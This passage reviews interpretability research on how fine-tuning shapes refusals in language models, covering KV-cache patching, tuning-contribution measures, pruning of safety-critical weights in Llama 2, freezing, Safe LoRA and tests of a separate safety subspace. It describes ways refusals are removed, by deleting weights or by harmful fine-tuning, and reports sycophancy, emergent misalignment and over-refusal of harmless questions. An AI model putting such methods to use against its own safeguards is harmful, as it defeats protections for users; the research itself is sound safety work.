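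The researchers multiplied ΔW by a factor α and added it to the instruction-tuned weights, as in task arithmetic. Increasing α separated the clusters further, as they had predicted. Raising α above 1 also made the supervised model harder to mislead while preserving its performance on safe requests. This is good evidence that the weight difference controls the behaviour, but because the whole difference was scaled, it doesn't show which part is responsible. Applying the part that writes in new directions and the remainder separately would be a better test of the proposed mechanism.

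### The checks on Llama

Jain and colleagues repeated some of the measurements on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, using ordinary safe and unsafe instructions structured like the artificial ones. In the chat versions of both models, safe and unsafe instructions formed separate clusters, mainly in the deeper layers. The researchers also measured how much the weight changes produced outputs in directions that the original matrices could not.

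These checks show that a similar pattern appears in real language models, but they can't isolate the effect of safety training. The researchers compared each chat model with the pretrained model, so the difference also included the effects of Meta's training in conversation and following instructions. Comparing an instruction-tuned Llama before and after safety training would match the artificial experiment more closely.

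The Llama checks also leave open how the mechanism relates to the one in GPT-2. Lee and colleagues describe small changes to many neurons, while Jain and colleagues describe a change that acts through a few directions. Both descriptions can be true of the same weight difference, since even a rank-one change can alter every neuron. But the studies examined different matrices and different behaviours, so they don't show whether both descriptions apply to the same change.

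### Where in the prompt a behaviour arises

A transformer applies the same weights to every token, so a weight difference cannot show at which tokens a behaviour arises. A model that has learned to refuse might compute the refusal while processing the prompt or only when it starts to answer. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) distinguished these possibilities by moving stored attention states between models.

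An attention layer computes a key and a value for each token, which are different from the MLP key and value vectors discussed above. When the layer processes a later token, it uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens to attend to, and takes information from their values. The model stores both in its KV cache to avoid computing them again. In a standard transformer, earlier tokens influence later ones only through these keys and values.

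Loos and Eberle used low-rank adapters to teach 12 narrow behaviours to three instruction-tuned models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They then had the unmodified model answer using the fine-tuned model's cache, to test whether that cache was sufficient for the behaviour. They also gave the fine-tuned model the unmodified model's cache, to test whether the behaviour depended on the fine-tuned cache.

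Response habits, such as always answering in German or refusing harmless requests, mostly transferred with the cache. The unmodified model adopted them when it used the fine-tuned model's cache, and the fine-tuned model mostly lost them when it used the unmodified model's cache. Sycophancy and emergent misalignment also largely transferred. For example, one version of Qwen2.5 trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The unmodified model gave no misaligned answers by itself, but it gave them 4.8% of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the answer.

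The cache mostly did not transfer new skills to the unmodified model. It did not enable that model to extract records in a required format or convert sentences into a formal structure, and it only partly transferred the ability to write words phonetically. These skills required the fine-tuned weights while the model wrote its answer. Loos and Eberle note that other researchers have trained caches specifically to carry reasoning abilities, so the result describes what ordinary fine-tuning stores in the cache, not a limit on what a cache can hold.

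Much of the effect came from a few tokens, especially those in the system prompt and in the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's answer. These tokens were the same in every training example, which may explain why the behaviour became attached to them. All the layers had adapters, so a list of changed weights would not have revealed the role of these tokens.

The training settings also affected whether a habit arose mainly while the model read the prompt or mainly while it wrote the answer. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the model trained to answer in German stopped doing so when it used the unmodified model's cache for all but the last prompt token. At 0.0001, it still answered in German 64% of the time. Full fine-tuning made the model less dependent on its cache at much lower learning rates than LoRA did. At 0.00003, fully fine-tuned models almost always answered in German,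 but their cache produced German in the unmodified model only 21% of the time.

The experiments don't cover the broad safety training that companies give their released models. But Loos and Eberle cite Lin and colleagues (2026), who found that most of the instruction-tuned models they tested became more harmful when reusing the base model's cache. Some ordinary safety behaviour therefore also seems to depend on how the fine-tuned model processes the prompt.

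### How much fine-tuning contributes to one answer

The influence of fine-tuning also varies from prompt to prompt. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, measure it by running each layer of the pretrained model on the fine-tuned model's residual stream x. This splits the fine-tuned layer's output exactly into two parts:

f_tuned(x) = f_base(x) + [f_tuned(x) − f_base(x)]

The first term is what the old layer would have added, and the term in brackets is the contribution of fine-tuning. They add up each part over all the layers at the last token of the prompt, giving totals B and F, and define the tuning contribution as

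TuCo = ‖F‖ / (‖B‖ + ‖F‖)

If B has size 9 and F has size 1, TuCo is 0.1.

As a basic check, Nuti and colleagues compared conversations of the kind used in fine-tuning with ordinary web text. A randomly chosen conversation had a higher TuCo than a randomly chosen web passage at least 89% of the time in eight of nine models, and 63% in the ninth. The conversations differ from web text in both format and content, so the check doesn't show which difference affects TuCo.

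They also multiplied the fine-tuning part by a factor between 0.75 and 1.25 in every layer to test whether it affects behaviour. Unlike scaling a task vector, this changes the layers' outputs and leaves the weights alone. A 25% increase made Llama 2 13B agree 24% more with statements of Christian belief. The best factor also improved accuracy on 71% of the tasks in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with average gains of 1.0% to 2.7%. These results support the claim that the size of this part matters, although the experiment scaled everything fine-tuning added at once.

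Comparing only the final states of the pretrained and fine-tuned models can miss an increase in fine-tuning's contribution inside the model. Nuti and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B prompts with many examples of refusals, followed by a harmless question. As they added examples, the two models' final states at first became more alike, while TuCo, which measures that contribution, rose.

TuCo was also lower in most models on prompts designed to get around safety training, and lower still when those prompts succeeded. This fits the idea that such prompts weaken the influence of fine-tuning. But TuCo measures only the size of that influence, so we can't tell from a low value whether the model has lost its tendency to refuse or some other effect of fine-tuning, such as its conversational style.

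## Safety-critical weights in Llama 2 chat models

A more direct way to find the weights behind refusals is to delete parts of an aligned model and see when it stops refusing. Wei, Huang and colleagues did this with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024). They looked for safety-critical weights, whose removal sharply reduces refusals but leaves most general ability intact. They call individual entries of a weight matrix "neurons", although the word usually refers to a whole unit in an MLP block, which has thousands of weights.

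### Scoring weights by their importance to refusals

Wei and colleagues gave Llama 2 harmful requests and collected the answers in which it declined. For each weight w, they estimated how much the model's loss on these refusals would change if w were zero:

importance of w = average of |w × ∂L/∂w|

The loss L is low when the model finds the refusal likely, and the derivative ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight w. If a weight is 0.02 and its derivative is 5, removing it changes the loss by an estimated 0.1, the product of the two. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly and considers one weight at a time, so it can miss a pair of weights that can each compensate for the other's removal.

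A weight can score highly without being specific to safety. To decline a request for help with fraud, a model has to understand the request, recognise that it is harmful and write a grammatical reply. Weights that support grammar matter just as much when the model answers a harmless request.

When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest refusal scores, the 7-billion-parameter model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. That is no better than guessing, which would average about 0.375 because three of the tests have two options and the other three usually have four. To avoid this loss, they scored every weight again on ordinary instructions and answers, and left in place those that ranked highly on both scores.

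The researchers also looked for safety-critical directions, which they call "ranks". For each weight matrix, they used SVD to find the output directions that mattered most while the model wrote refusals, then kept only the part at right angles to the directions that mattered most for ordinary answers. These directions come from the aligned model's outputs, not from a weight difference, although the paper uses ΔW for the part they remove.

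### Important weights and changed weights

Wei and colleagues scored the aligned model alone and never subtracted the base model. Their results show which weights refusals depend on, and these need not be the weights that alignment training changed. Suppose that a model refuses when the following signal is large:

r = w₁ × w₂ × x

Here x is 1 for a harmful request and 0 otherwise. Pre-training sets w₁ to 2, which lets the model detect harmful requests. Alignment training then raises w₂ from 0 to 1, which connects the detection to a refusal. Only w₂ appears in the weight difference, but setting either weight to zero stops the refusals, and both weights get the same importance score because w × ∂r/∂w equals r for each.

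The score estimates the effect of setting a weight to zero. Multiplying the derivative by the weight's change, w_post − w_base, instead of by w would estimate the effect of undoing fine-tuning. In the example, w₁ would then score zero. Setting a weight to zero is also a harsher test than resetting it to its base value, because it removes whatever pre-training put there.

The base versions of Llama 2 are public, so researchers could check how many of the safety-critical weights are also among those that changed most during fine-tuning. Neither Wei and colleagues nor the later studies discussed here measured this overlap.

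### Removing the safety-critical weights

The safety-critical weights made up less than 3% of the 7-billion-parameter model. Without them, the model failed to refuse over 90% of plain harmful requests, up from 0%, while its accuracy stayed above 0.5. In one case, removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions in each matrix (about 2.5%) was enough for the model to fail to refuse 71% of these requests, with accuracy at 0.58.

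Three percent of the weights is still about 200 million. The loss of accuracy is also larger than the raw scores suggest. One version of the model that failed to refuse 92% of the requests scored 0.51 on the six tests, about 0.135 above guessing. The original model scored about 0.205 above guessing, so the modified version lost roughly a third of the measured ability.

The direction-based result is better evidence that refusals can be reduced without reducing general ability, because the smaller model lost almost no accuracy, although it still refused 29% of the requests. The larger model showed a sharper trade-off. In the cases the paper lists where its accuracy stayed at 0.60 or above, it still refused between 59% and 70% of requests. In another case it refused only 9%, but its accuracy fell to 0.52.

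Wei and colleagues counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as compliance, so garbled, off-topic or uselessly vague answers would count too. This matters most where the removal also damaged general ability, because some of the supposed compliance may come from a model that no longer writes well. The accuracy tests can't show whether this happened, because the model only chooses between given options and doesn't write anything.

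The main experiment also lacks a control using a random set of weights of equal size. In a separate experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model, removing a random 10% of the weights reduced accuracy to below 0.5 and made the model less safe. Removing the weights with the lowest safety scores left accuracy largely stable and slightly improved the model's resistance to attacks, so the scores contain information about safety. In the 13-billion-parameter model, however, one of the two scoring methods gave the opposite result.

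### Attention layers, MLP layers and probes

Wei and colleagues compared the top 5% of weights for refusals with the top 5% for general ability in every matrix. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The overlap was lower in the MLP layers than in the attention layers, and a similar comparison of directions gave the same pattern. They suggest that MLP layers keep the two kinds of behaviour more separate. The scores are consistent with this, but removing weights from only one type of layer at a time would test it more directly.

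They also trained a linear probe on the output of each of the smaller model's 1,024 attention heads to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones. About half of the probes were more than 95% accurate, and the least accurate reached 78%. But removing the heads with the most accurate probes reduced refusals less than removing safety-critical weights did, when both left the model with the same general accuracy.

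Since nearly every head contains information about harmfulness, finding it in one head is weak evidence that refusals depend on that head. The comparison isn't entirely fair to probing, because deleting a whole head also removes everything else it does. Still, it shows why accurately predicting harmfulness from a head's activations can't replace intervening on the head.

### Freezing the weights during further training

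Fine-tuning an aligned model on harmless examples can accidentally weaken its refusals. If refusals depend on a small set of weights, freezing those weights might preserve the refusals. Wei and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary instructions while freezing the weights with the highest safety scores. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse afterwards.

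| Share of the model's weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

The frozen set was far larger than the safety-critical set and should have contained nearly all of it, because the safety-critical weights come from near the top of the ranking used to choose the frozen weights. Even with two thirds of the model frozen, fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples removed most of the refusals.

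Deleting the safety-critical weights shows that the aligned model needs them to refuse. The freezing experiment shows that keeping them at their old values is not enough to preserve refusals, because training the other weights can still change the inputs they receive.

Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning created new routes around the old safety mechanism, which is consistent with Lee and colleagues' account of toxicity in GPT-2. Another possibility is that the old mechanism still works but a stronger tendency to answer now outweighs it. Comparing the frozen weights' contribution to the output before and after fine-tuning would help distinguish these explanations.

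This result limits what anyone can learn by watching the safety-critical weights for changes. The difference between the models before and after this fine-tuning would be zero at every frozen weight, yet the model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to 11%. The change in behaviour came entirely from weights with lower safety scores.

Freezing did help when there were only 10 training examples. The benefit may have nothing to do with safety, since freezing two thirds of a model limits its ability to learn anything. A run with a random two thirds frozen would show how much of the protection came from the choice of weights.

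Other researchers disagree about whether freezing preserves safety during fine-tuning. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) note in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* that two other groups reported that it did. One group froze whole rows or columns of weight matrices and the other froze several consecutive layers, so the experiments are not directly comparable. Li and colleagues could not identify a unique set of safety layers with the second group's method. They also suggest that a model may compensate for a frozen region by using other neurons to do a similar job, which would make any fixed region hard to protect.

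### Whether different data identify the same weights

If safety-critical weights are a fixed part of a model, different collections of harmful requests should identify the same ones. Li and colleagues tested this by repeating the scoring with ten collections. For each model, they divided the number of weights identified with all ten by the number identified with at least one.

In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, this ratio was between 0.29 and 0.42, depending on how many weights Li and colleagues selected. It fell to between 0.17 and 0.24 after they excluded weights that also matter for ordinary answers. The figures were similar for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, a Mistral model and Qwen2.5-7B. They conclude that current methods don't find a stable safety region independent of the data, and they see this as consistent with an earlier failure to find a separate safety subspace.

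The ratio is a strict measure when it covers ten selections at once. Suppose each selection has 100 weights, of which 70 are in all ten selections and 30 are in no other. The ratio is then 70 / (70 + 10 × 30) = 0.19, even though any two selections share 70% of their weights. A much smaller set of weights common to all ten could give the same ratio, so the published figures don't determine how large that set is. But ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost nothing in common, so the scoring does select some of the same weights repeatedly.

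The rest of each selection seems to depend on the subject of the requests. When each collection covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, collections with more similar content tended to yield more of the same weights, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. A map of safety-critical weights may therefore partly reflect the subjects the researcher included.

Li and colleagues compared only the lists of weights and did not test the effect of removing each selection. Removing either of two selections with little overlap might reduce refusals equally well, just as different random tenths of a weight difference could support the same ability. Unstable lists are therefore strong evidence against a single correct set of weights, but only weak evidence about what any particular set does.

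### Weights behind harmful answers in newer models

Llama 2 dates from 2023. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on more recent models in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. Two of the team also worked on the Llama 2 study. They looked for the weights a model needs to produce harmful answers, rather than those it needs to refuse, in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B.

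Their scoring is similar but keeps the sign of each estimated effect, so it selects only weights whose removal should make a harmful answer less likely. Setting 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights to zero (about 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model) sharply reduced harmful answers. The reduction persisted when the researchers had disabled the model's refusals, so it did not come only from more frequent refusals.

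This study avoids several weaknesses of the earlier one. A classifier scored each answer on whether it gave specific and relevant help, so an answer without a refusal phrase did not automatically count as harmful. Neither a similarly sized random set of weights nor the next weights in the ranking had the same effect. The tests of general ability also required the models to write code, solve mathematics problems and follow instructions.

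The selected weights were still not entirely specific to harmful answers. Instruction following suffered most, and the models became too cautious, refusing, for example, harmless questions about personal finance. The same method failed to separate factual knowledge from other abilities, which suggests that it doesn't find a small, separable set of weights for every behaviour.

Orgad and colleagues claim that the selected weights are necessary for harmful answers, but not that they are sufficient. Setting all the other weights to zero would not test sufficiency, because the resulting model couldn't do anything. Grafting avoids that problem but requires the weight difference, which they did not compute. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers without returning the selected weights to their old values, although some of these had the form of a harmful answer without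 usable content. The selected weights were therefore necessary only to the model as it stood before this fine-tuning.

The same study comes closest to showing what alignment training changed. Orgad and colleagues removed increasing numbers of weights from pretrained models and their aligned versions, then compared the drop in harmful answers with the loss of general ability. In the aligned versions, they could remove more of the harmful behaviour for the same loss of general ability.

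They also followed OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, through its training stages. After supervised fine-tuning, disabling refusals removed most of the separation between harmful answers and general ability. From the DPO stage on, part of the separation remained even with refusals disabled. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction training but no explicit alignment training, showed no such separation with its refusals disabled.

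This is good evidence that the model's organisation changed during training, though Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of alignment from that of additional training. It doesn't show which weights changed. DPO might have changed the selected weights, or changed other weights so that harmful answers came to depend on the selected ones. Subtracting successive OLMo checkpoints would be an obvious next step.

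In another experiment, they removed selected weights before fine-tuning models on bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. The models still learned to give the bad advice, but they gave fewer misaligned answers on other subjects. Removing random weights did not have this effect. The spread of misalignment therefore depended partly on weights the model had before fine-tuning. A weight difference includes such weights only to the extent that fine-tuning changed them.

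### The same test on sycophancy

Removing weights can also test explanations of other behaviours. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) applied the method of Orgad and colleagues to factual sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user doubts it or prefers a wrong one. They set 1,000 weights to zero in each of two instruction-tuned models and measured how often a user's comment made the model change a correct answer.

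| Correct answers that the model changed | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.4% | 51.3% |
| 1,000 selected weights removed | 37.5% | 29.4% |
| 1,000 random weights removed | 57.4% | 50.8% |

The random set of weights came from the same matrices as the selected set and was similar in size, so neither the number of weights removed nor the matrices they came from explains the effect. The reduction also held on questions that were not used to select the weights, and when users argued back after hearing the answer. In the latter case, the share of answers that Llama changed fell from 84.7% to 48.6%.

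Both models kept most of their general ability. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 57.0% to 57.7%, while Qwen's fell from 67.9% to 64.3%. Both models could still learn the meanings of made-up labels from examples in the prompt, so they had not lost the general ability to use new information.

Removing the 1,000 weights affected more than sycophancy, though these checks did not show it. Shapira and colleagues also tested how the models respond to sources described as reliable, such as textbooks and experts. After the removal, the models were less likely to accept a correction from such a source, even when their first answer was wrong. In Llama, a source's correct statement raised the log-odds of the right answer (a scale on which zero means even odds) by 6.14 before the removal and by only 2.86 after it.

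Selecting weights with examples of models accepting claims from reliable sources recovered about a third of the original 1,000. Repeating the sycophancy selection with different examples recovered 70% to 85%. The two behaviours therefore seem to share some, but not all, of the weights they depend on. The examples of behaviour to preserve did not include useful corrections, so the method was not set up to protect the weights behind them. Adding such examples would test whether the two behaviours can be separated.

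The removal also had a narrower effect than the word "sycophancy" suggests, since it did not consistently reduce excessive praise for a user's work or agreement with a user's moral views. The 1,000 weights seem to affect how readily a model changes a factual answer when someone contradicts it, whether or not the change is justified. Like the Llama 2 study, this one examined only finished models, so it can't show whether the base models already had that tendency or training to please users produced it.

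## A test for a separate safety subspace

If refusals depended on their own set of directions in weight space, developers could protect them during later fine-tuning by controlling how new weight changes relate to those directions. Several defences assume that safety has its own subspace, which is the set of all combinations of some chosen directions, and some derive it from the weight difference between an aligned model and its base.

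### Defences that use the alignment difference

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, try to keep later fine-tuning from weakening an aligned model's refusals. They assume that weight space is structured well enough for the difference

Δ_A = W_aligned − W_base

to represent safety. Their hypothesis is that fine-tuning becomes risky when its update points away from Δ_A. Safe LoRA therefore projects each layer's low-rank update onto Δ_A and compares the result with the original. In the layers where the two differ most, it replaces the update with its projection. The method needs no extra data or training, because many developers publish both the base and chat versions of their models.

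The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which failed to refuse 3.0% of harmful requests before fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | Not refused, ordinary LoRA | Not refused, Safe LoRA | Task score, ordinary LoRA | Task score, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.8% | 3.0% | 4.54 of 10 | 6.34 of 10 |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 45.5% | 8.8% | 50.7% | 49.8% |
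| About 50,000 ordinary instructions | 86.7% | 6.7% | 5.06 of 10 | 5.62 of 10 |

The most impressive result is for dialogue summaries, on which the model had scored 34% before training. It therefore kept nearly all of what it had learned, and it also refused far more harmful requests. The method changed the updates in only about 11% of the layers. In a Gemma model trained on the same mixture, failures to refuse fell from 93.3% to 32.4%.

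For the purely harmful data, Hsu and colleagues projected every layer, and the model's scores returned almost exactly to their values before fine-tuning (3.0% and 6.31). The same would happen if the projection removed most of the update, whatever its direction.

The formulas make this a real possibility. The exact projection is

Δ_A(Δ_AᵀΔ_A)⁻¹Δ_Aᵀ

If Δ_A is a square matrix of full rank, this product is the identity matrix, so it leaves every update unchanged. Hsu and colleagues trained only query and value matrices, which are square in this model. Their exact version still reduced harmful answers, so the matrix they computed can't have been close to the identity, perhaps because Δ_A had some singular values near zero.

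Hsu and colleagues used a faster formula for their main results, Δ_AΔ_Aᵀ/‖Δ_A‖, where ‖Δ_A‖ is the Frobenius norm. This is not a true projection, because it multiplies the part of the update along each output direction of Δ_A by σ²/‖Δ_A‖, where σ is the singular value for that direction. If Δ_A has singular values of 0.3 and 0.1, its norm is about 0.32 and the two factors are 0.28 and 0.03, so the update shrinks in both directions. They compared their method with other defences, but not with using a random matrix of the same size or shrinking the update equally in the same layers. Without those controls, the results show that the method works in these models, but not that it works because Δ_A represents safety.

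Δ_A also contains everything else the model learned in chat training, as Hsu and colleagues acknowledge. *SafeMERGE* (2025) built the subspace for a Qwen-2 model in two ways, one of them using a model tuned on 500 safety examples, and most of the projections came out the same. Either Δ_A mostly reflects safety, or the method isn't sensitive to the choice of subspace.

In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) give better evidence about particular directions. They trained the base version of Llama 2 7B with DPO on human preferences, then added only the leading directions of the resulting weight difference to the base model. The directions passed this sufficiency test, as six per matrix brought the base model's rate of harmful answers to within one percentage point of the fully aligned model's.

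They then strengthened those six directions by adding another 1.25 times their part of the weight difference to the aligned model. After fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, the strengthened model gave harmful answers to 7% of requests, compared with 52% for the original aligned model. After fine-tuning on purely harmful examples, the strengthened model gave harmful answers to 9% and the original to 63%. Strengthening hardly changed accuracy after training on school mathematics (36.5%, compared with 37.1% for the original). A few leading directions can therefore produce refusals, and strengthening them makes refusals harder to undo. The same directions might also affect other behaviours, which a sufficiency test doesn't measure.

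### Measuring how updates relate to a subspace

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether such subspaces are specific to safety, using five models from the Llama and Qwen families with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They applied SVD to the alignment difference, Δ_A = UΣVᵀ, and kept the first k columns of U, the leading output directions. The projection onto these directions is

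P_k = U_k U_kᵀ

When further training changes the aligned model by Δ_T, P_kΔ_T is the part of the update that writes in the k leading directions, and (I − P_k)Δ_T is the remainder.

Suppose that there is one leading direction, u = (0.6, 0.8), and that one column of the update is (2, 1). Its component along u is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the projection keeps 2u = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The squared length of the column is 5 and that of the projected part is 4, so the projection keeps 80% of what Ponkshe and colleagues call the energy. For the whole update,

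energy kept = ‖P_kΔ_T‖² / ‖Δ_T‖²

A random subspace with a quarter of the available dimensions keeps a quarter of the energy on average.

They also compared the leading directions of two different updates. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, of dimensions k₁ and k₂, then

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The result is 1 if one subspace contains the other and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two planes that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of 0.5. Whether 0.5 is high depends on the number of dimensions d, because random subspaces have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d. Two random planes average 0.67 in three dimensions but 0.02 in a hundred.

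### Useful and harmful updates in the same directions

Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned each aligned model separately on 20,000 mathematics problems from MetaMathQA and on 4,000 unsafe answers from BeaverTails. They projected each update onto the leading directions of Δ_A and added only the projected part to the aligned model. For comparison, they also projected the updates onto randomly chosen singular vectors of Δ_A and onto directions from a random matrix. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

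The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B, with randomly chosen singular vectors as the control.

| Directions kept | Mathematics accuracy, leading | Mathematics accuracy, random | Harm score, leading | Harm score, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| 1% | 0.21 | 0.20 | 1.81 | 1.74 |
| 25% | 0.24 | 0.23 | 2.34 | 1.91 |
| 50% | 0.26 | 0.25 | 2.61 | 2.09 |
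| 75% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 2.90 | 2.63 |
| 99% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 3.15 | 3.13 |
| All (full update) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 3.41 | 3.41 |

Both updates had about as much energy in the leading directions as in random ones, so neither was concentrated there. But the part of each update in the leading directions had more effect on behaviour. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any update in these directions tends to change the model strongly, whether towards better mathematics or more harmful answers.

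The evidence that the leading directions strengthen learning is stronger for harm than for mathematics. In Llama 2 7B, the leading quarter of the directions preserved 36% of the increase in harm, compared with 10% for a random quarter. For mathematics, the leading quarter beat the random one by one percentage point, about 13 of the 1,319 test problems, which could easily be chance. The advantage for mathematics was clearer in the two smallest models. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the leading quarter preserved 43% of the gain in accuracy and a random quarter 21%. In Qwen2.5 7B, the leading quarter preserved none of the gain. The claim that the leading directions strengthen both kinds of learning therefore depends mainly on the results from the small models.

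The harm scores also seem noisy. Leaving out a random 1% of the directions lowered Llama 2's score from 3.41 to 3.13, which is a surprisingly large drop. The gap of 0.43 at 25% is larger than this drop, and the leading directions gave a higher harm score than random ones at that level in all five models.

This is a problem for the reasoning behind Safe LoRA. If Δ_A represented safety, keeping only the part of a harmful update that lies in Δ_A's leading directions should make the update safer than keeping a random part of equal energy. In these experiments, it made the update more harmful.

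The 1% row suggests how a projection could still appear to protect safety. Keeping only 1% of the directions, or 40 in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, removed nearly all the harm whether those directions were leading or random, but it also removed nearly all the gain in mathematics. Ponkshe and colleagues used full fine-tuning and projected every matrix, however, so their experiment doesn't explain how Safe LoRA kept the summarisation ability the model had learned while changing only a few layers.

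A second version of the test used a difference meant to isolate safety, obtained by training the base models only on safe answers from BeaverTails. This version is less informative because the training did not make the models very safe. Llama 2 7B scored 3.54 for harm after this training, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for Meta's chat version. Harmful fine-tuning then raised the score only to 3.84, which left little added harm for any projection to separate. A check on Llama 3.2 1B, with DPO as the safety training, agreed with the main results.

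### Removing the leading directions

Safe LoRA keeps the part of an update that lies inside a supposed safety subspace, while other defences keep new training out of that subspace. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025), for example, uses harmful prompts to find the components of the weights that matter for safety, freezes them and trains the others. If harmful training did its damage by overwriting a separate safety subspace, removing the part of the update in that subspace should undo the harm and leave the useful learning intact.

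Ponkshe and colleagues tested this on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples. They used (I − P_k)Δ_T to remove the part of the update in the leading directions. As they removed more directions, the harm score and mathematics accuracy fell together. Removing the leading directions reduced accuracy faster than removing random ones, but reduced harm at about the same rate. The paper's tables for this experiment are labelled as results for keeping the leading directions, so they can't be used to confirm the size of the drops.

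Scores on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, stayed at about 61–62% in one of the two models checked and 64–65% in the other. Refusals of harmless requests also remained rare, so neither general damage nor refusing everything explains the lower harm scores. Applying the projection to one layer at a time, in ten layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B, did not separate harm from usefulness either.

The subspaces that Ponkshe and colleagues chose failed this specificity test. This result is good evidence against filtering an update with the leading output directions of Δ_A, but another choice of directions could still work.

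### Which updates overlap most

Ponkshe and colleagues also looked beyond the directions of Δ_A by measuring how much the alignment, harmful and useful updates overlapped. They expected that if safety had its own subspace, the alignment and harmful updates would share it, since alignment training builds refusals and harmful training removes them. Every pair overlapped more than random subspaces would, but the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. The alignment and harmful updates were not the most overlapping pair in any layer of any model.

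Part of the overlap between the useful and harmful updates could come from their shared training conditions rather than their data. Both updates started from the same aligned model and came from short training runs with similar settings, while the alignment update came from a company's much longer training of the base model. But these shared conditions don't explain the result for the models trained only on safe answers. In those models, the largest overlap was between the useful update and the safety update, even though the useful and harmful updates still had the same starting point.

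*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found that using LoRA to train a model to refuse produces an update largely orthogonal to the original weights' subspace. This need not contradict the result from Ponkshe and colleagues, who compared updates with each other rather than with the original weights. Two updates can both be orthogonal to the original weights and still point in the same direction.

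### Where a safety-specific part could still be

The projection P_k restricts only what an update writes, not which inputs it responds to. Take two updates with the same output direction u and perpendicular input directions v₁ and v₂:

Δ₁ = uv₁ᵀ and Δ₂ = uv₂ᵀ

If harmful requests produce layer inputs along v₁ and mathematics problems produce inputs along v₂, the two updates affect entirely different prompts. Yet their output overlap is 1, so any projection onto output directions keeps or removes the same share of both. This matters for safety because Jain and colleagues found that leading pieces of a safety update responded strongly to unsafe requests and barely to safe ones. A test that also projects onto input directions could detect a separation that this one misses.

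The ranking by singular value is another limitation, because the leading part of Δ_A could leave out a direction that refusals depend on if the weights changed little in that direction. The smallest subspace tested was also fairly large. In Llama 2 7B it had 40 directions per matrix, while Perin and colleagues needed only six to reproduce the safety of their own DPO model.

Mathematics was the only useful skill tested in the weight experiments. Harmful training and mathematics training might overlap because both teach a format for answering, and tasks such as translation or summarisation might overlap less with harmful training. Ponkshe and colleagues also note that they tested only linear subspaces, so they could have missed a separation that follows a curved surface or depends on a combination of conditions.

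They ran a similar experiment on activations, comparing mathematics prompts with two sets of harmful prompts. The leading subspaces of the mathematics and harmful activations overlapped more than expected by chance, and sometimes more than the subspaces of the two harmful sets overlapped with each other. They take this as evidence that the model has no separate safety region in activation space.

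A model's activations can still distinguish harmful from harmless prompts when the two subspaces overlap heavily. Suppose harmless prompts produce the activations (1, 1) and (−1, 1), while harmful prompts produce (1, −1) and (−1, −1). Each pair spans the whole plane, so the overlap is 1, but the sign of the second number separates them perfectly. The linear probes that Wei and colleagues trained on Llama 2's attention heads show that real models can separate harmful from harmless instructions in this way. The activation experiment is therefore evidence against separate subspaces, but not against a direction that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt.

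### Finding the subspace from gradients instead

Several studies from 2026 still describe safety as low-dimensional, but they choose directions by how strongly a change would affect refusals, not by how far the weights moved. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) computed gradients on safety examples and on ordinary tasks. The safety gradients lay in a low-rank subspace, while the task gradients spread over many more directions and often partly opposed the safety gradients. A single safety example was enough to estimate the main safety direction. Their defence removes the conflicting part of each task gradient during training, and they report that it recovers nearly all of the original safety.

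In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar concentration using the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much small weight changes alter a model's probabilities for its answers. They computed the 64 most sensitive directions in each part of the network. The top direction accounted for 49% of the total for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions.

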